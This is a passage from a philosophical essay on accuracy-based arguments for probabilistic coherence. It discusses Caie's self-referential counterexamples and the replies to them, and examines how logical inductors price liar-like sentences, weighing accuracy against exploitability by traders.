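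A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between an agent's credences and the truth values, with true counting as 1 and false as 0. In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce used measures of this kind to defend the laws of probability. If an agent's credences break those laws, some other set of credences is closer to the truth whatever the world is like.

Michael Caie attacked this defence in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013). In the abstract on PhilPeople, he rejects the claim that coherent credences, which obey the laws of probability, are always best for accuracy. His example, as Campbell-Moore presents it, is a sentence π equivalent to "my credence in π is not 1/2 or more". The table shows an agent's combined score on π and its negation.

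| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | Is π true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | yes | 0.5625 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | no | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 |

No coherent credences in π and not-π score better than 1/2 in each. But a credence of 1/2 in π makes π false, so the agent can halve its score (lower is better) by becoming certain of not-π. Its two credences then add up to 1.5.

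By Joyce's argument, credences of 1/4 in π and 3/4 in its negation are better than 1/2 and 1, because they are less inaccurate whether π is false (0.0625 instead of 0.125) or true (0.5625 instead of 0.625). But an agent that switched to 1/4 and 3/4 would make π true, so its inaccuracy would rise from 0.125 to 0.5625. Caie therefore scores each set of credences only in the situation that would arise if the agent held them.

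Caie's second argument is from self-knowledge. Its main premise, as Schechter states it, is that a rational agent could be more than 50% confident that its credence in a sentence is at least 1/2 whenever it is at least 1/2, and more than 50% confident that it is below 1/2 whenever it is below 1/2. A coherent agent can't do this when the sentence is π, just as it can't have exact self-knowledge in that case, but an agent with credences of 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π can.

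### Campbell-Moore's objections

The PhilPeople abstract of Campbell-Moore's 2015 reply to Caie lists several objections, which her dissertation develops. One is that Caie's two arguments conflict. Let δ be equivalent to "my credence in δ is at most 1/2". A credence of exactly 1/2 makes δ true and has a squared error of 0.25. Any lower credence also makes δ true but has a larger error, and any higher one makes δ false and has a larger error too. By Caie's standard of accuracy, the best credence in δ is therefore 1/2. But then the agent's credence in δ is at most 1/2 and the agent is only 50% confident of this, so it still lacks self-knowledge even after giving up the laws of probability.

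Caie's standard also permits stranger credences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. If negative credences are possible, the best one is −1/4, with a squared error of 1/16. We could require credences to lie between 0 and 1, but accuracy would no longer explain why they should. The standard can also favour different credences in π and a trivially equivalent sentence such as "π or π". The agent does best with a credence of 1/2 in π, which makes both sentences false, and 0 in "π or π".

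The best credences also depend on how we measure error. Let a sentence be true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and its credence in the negation is at least 0.2. Two sets of credences compete, and the sentence is true under both:

| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
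| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The first row has the lower absolute error, and the second has the lower squared error. Most pairs of measures conflict in this way for some sentence, whereas Joyce's original argument works for a wide range of measures. Campbell-Moore also shows that minimising absolute error amounts to minimising the average loss that a bookmaker could guarantee if the agent bet according to its credences. An agent that minimises squared error may therefore accept larger guaranteed losses than necessary.

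The objection from self-knowledge is the most damaging, because it uses a kind of premise that Caie himself relied on. The other objections show how much else a defender of Caie has to give up, but someone who already accepts incoherent credences might be willing to give up those things too.

### Should a belief get credit for making itself accurate?

Greaves devised a case in which an agent can become more accurate overall by denying something obviously true. Emily sees a child in front of her. Ten other children may come out to play, each with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that the first child is there.

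If x is 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Emily's best credence about each is 1/2, so her expected squared error is 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If x is 0, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain of it. Her only error is then 1, for the child she can see, so her total error is lower if she disbelieves what she sees.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, distinguish between adopting a belief and being in the resulting state of belief. Adopting a belief is an act, so we judge it by its effects, including any accuracy it brings about, but we judge a state of belief by how well it fits the world as it is. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective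 then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, so changing the world to match a belief doesn't count in the belief's favor.

On this view, Emily's denial is an effective way to gain accuracy, but the belief it leaves her with is irrational. Konek and Levinstein say that their treatment extends naturally to Caie's cases.

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr also rejects Caie's conclusion but points out a drawback of doing so. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Suppose your earlier credences imply that, given this information, a handstand is 50% likely. The standard rule for learning from evidence then gives you a credence of 1/2. A credence of n has an expected squared error of n(1 − n), which is 0 when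 n is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when n is 1/2, so the standard rule leads to the least accurate credence available.

Carr accepts the standard rule here and concludes that rational credences do not maximise accuracy in the ordinary sense of choosing the option with the best results. But the accuracy arguments were appealing because they derived the laws of probability from the aim of believing what is true. If we ignore the effects of a credence on its own accuracy, we keep the laws but lose that explanation for them, and Carr thinks we still need a new one.

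Caie's later paper *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* (2018) raises a problem for the view that being rational means maximising the expected value of one's credences. According to PhilPeople's summary, that view often makes all credences rational, makes none rational, or gives no verdict. This is roughly because an agent's credences often contain too little information about how the relevant facts depend on those credences.

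### Why judging the state does not settle the matter

Campbell-Moore sides with Konek and Levinstein, but shows that judging states of belief can mean two things. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/3 in π and 2/3 in not-π, and wants to know which credences are most accurate by its own judgment.

It could compute the expected squared error of every alternative, treating π as 1/3 likely. Its present credences would then have the lowest expected error, but so would any coherent credences, so this test is too easy to pass. In Campbell-Moore's example, Sophie is certain that a coin has landed tails and that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent and pass the test, even though her credence in heads is actually 0.

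Alternatively, the agent can use what it knows about itself. Its credence in π is 1/3, which is below 1/2, so π is true and the most accurate credence in π would be 1. But if it adopts that credence, π becomes false and 0 looks best, then 1 again. Campbell-Moore prefers this second test and shows that its corrections are the steps of her possible-worlds revision theory. No ordinary credences are stable under the test, so she looks for stable states that assign ranges, or sets of probabilities, instead of single numbers. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that an agent should suspend judgment about such a sentence.

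The second test assumes that the agent knows which side of the threshold its credence is on. A logical inductor does not know this about its 0.8-liars on the day in question, and gives only about an 80% probability to the price being below 80 cents. If it treats the truth of the sentence as fixed, a price of x has an expected squared error of

0.8·(1 − x)² + 0.2·x²,

which is lowest at x = 0.8. The price therefore looks best from the inductor's own perspective, and Sophie's mistake does not arise, because on late days the inductor is right about its prices to within a small margin. This is a good reply to the worry that no credence can be stable, though it works only for a reasoner that cannot tell in time exactly what its own price is.

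### The inductor is less accurate than a simple rule

Now compare two ways of pricing a long sequence of 0.8-liars. A steady agent always sets a price just below 80 cents, which makes every sentence true. Its squared error is close to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 each time. A logical inductor's price is also close to 80 cents, but suppose only 80% of its sentences are true. Its average squared error is then about

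0.8·(0.2)² + 0.2·(0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16,

four times as large. The steady agent also does better on absolute error, 0.2 against 0.32.

With a threshold of 80 cents, the steady agent has no best price. A price of 79.9 cents is more accurate than 79, and 79.99 is more accurate still, but at exactly 80 cents the sentence becomes false and the squared error jumps to 0.64. For a threshold p below 1/2, the best price is p itself, which makes every sentence false and gives a squared error of p².

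| Threshold p | Steady agent sets its price | Steady agent's squared error | Inductor's average, if a fraction p of its liars are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | at p | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | at p, or just below | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | just below p | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | just below p | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | just below p | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The inductor's column relies on the fraction of true sentences settling at p, which the theorems about logical inductors do not guarantee. If a fraction F of the 0.8-liars so far are true, the inductor's average squared error is about 0.64 − 0.6·F. If F kept swinging between 70% and 90%, the average error would swing between 0.22 and 0.10. But F must come arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, so the average error keeps returning to about 0.16. No logical inductor can therefore stay well below 0.16 forever. For liars spaced far enough apart, F converges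 to 80% and the average error converges to 0.16.

At p = 0.5, we don't need to assume anything about frequencies. The price is about half a dollar away from the truth whether the sentence is true or false, so the squared error is about 0.25 every time and the two policies tie. But both policies use coherent prices, and Caie's incoherent credences have a lower error if we also score the negation of each sentence. Credences of 1/2 and 1 give an average squared error of 0.125, while the inductor's prices for the two sentences, both near 50 cents, give an average of 0.25.

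### What the traders punish

Traders would exploit both of the more accurate agents. If the steady agent prices each 0.8-liar at 79 cents, a trader who buys one share at a time gains 21 cents on each. Setting prices ever closer to 80 cents doesn't prevent this, because every share priced below 80 cents still pays at least 20 cents more than it costs.

Caie's agent is even easier to exploit. A trader sells it one share of π for 50 cents and one share of not-π for $1. Exactly one of the two shares will pay out, so the trader receives $1.50, owes $1, and makes 50 cents a day whether or not π is true.

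We can see why accuracy and inexploitability come apart by splitting the average squared error in two. For an agent that always sets the price x, when a fraction f of the sentences are true, the average squared error is

(x − f)² + f·(1 − f).

The first term measures bias, the gap between the price and the frequency of truth. A trader who buys or sells every sentence makes money only from this gap. The second measures how mixed the truth values are. A weather forecaster who always gives the same probability can reduce the total error only by reducing bias, because the forecast doesn't affect how often it rains. But prices affect how often liar sentences are true. The steady agent has a bias of 0.2, but this keeps the truth values all the same, so it scores 0.04 + 0. The inductor has no bias but gets mixed truth values, so it scores 0 + 0.16.

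This weakens the usual argument that exploitability is a fault in someone's beliefs. An agent that never bets loses no money to traders, but its exploitability still seems to matter because a successful trader has found a pattern the agent could have used to improve its forecasts. With the liars, the steady agent can't use the pattern that way. If it raises its prices to $1 because all the sentences have been true so far, the next ones will be false. If it adopts the inductor's prices instead, its squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

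The steady agent's beliefs are still flawed. If it follows a simple rule such as "always set the price at 79 cents", its theory can quickly prove that each price is below 80 cents, and therefore that each sentence is true. The agent then assigns 79% to statements it could easily prove. It must also either give a low price to "my price for this sentence is below 80 cents", and so be wrong about itself, or give that sentence a high price, and so price two provably equivalent sentences differently. By Konek and Levinstein's standard, its credences fit the world badly given what it can work out, even though adopting them was a good way to get a low score. The inductor has no such proof on day n, because an efficient trader cannot tell in time which side of the threshold the inductor's price is on.

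Inexploitability supports a price near the threshold for a reasoner that faces such sentences repeatedly, wants its beliefs to agree with what it can efficiently prove, and does not count its own influence on the truth as a success. Someone who wants only the lowest squared error, by whatever means, has no reason to prefer the inductor at p = 0.8.

### How far inexploitability can be a standard of rationality

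Whether a price can be exploited depends on which traders we allow. A trader whose orders could jump at 80 cents would profit at every price, so no price would be acceptable if we allowed all traders. Campbell-Moore similarly finds that, with self-referential sentences, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent that bets according to its credences, whatever they are. She concludes that an agent in this position should not bet that way.

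Logical induction still uses bets to judge prices, but it restricts which traders can make them. One defence of this restriction is that a standard no prices can meet can't distinguish good prices from bad ones. Another is that real observers can read a degree of belief only to a finite precision. The second defence fits people better than it fits the inductor, whose prices are exact fractions that anyone can look up. The standard also depends on the limit on traders' computing time, since anyone with enough time to run the pricing program has no reason to price the sentence near 80 cents.

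Passing the test doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An inductor may price its 0.8-truth-tellers near 80 cents forever, and its average squared error would then keep returning to about 0.16. Prices of $1 or $0 would be exactly right, with zero error. Neither Caie's standard nor a preference for well-fitting states of belief gives a reason to choose 80 cents over these extremes, but the traders can't force the price to move.

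The logical induction criterion also covers only infinite sequences. Alice is waiting for one decision, and a logical inductor could assign any price to that single sentence without letting a trader gain more than a finite amount. Caie's standard, Konek and Levinstein's distinction and Bowen's suspension of judgment all apply to her case. The criterion becomes relevant only if she faces an endless series of such decisions, and even then it does not constrain her credence on any particular occasion.
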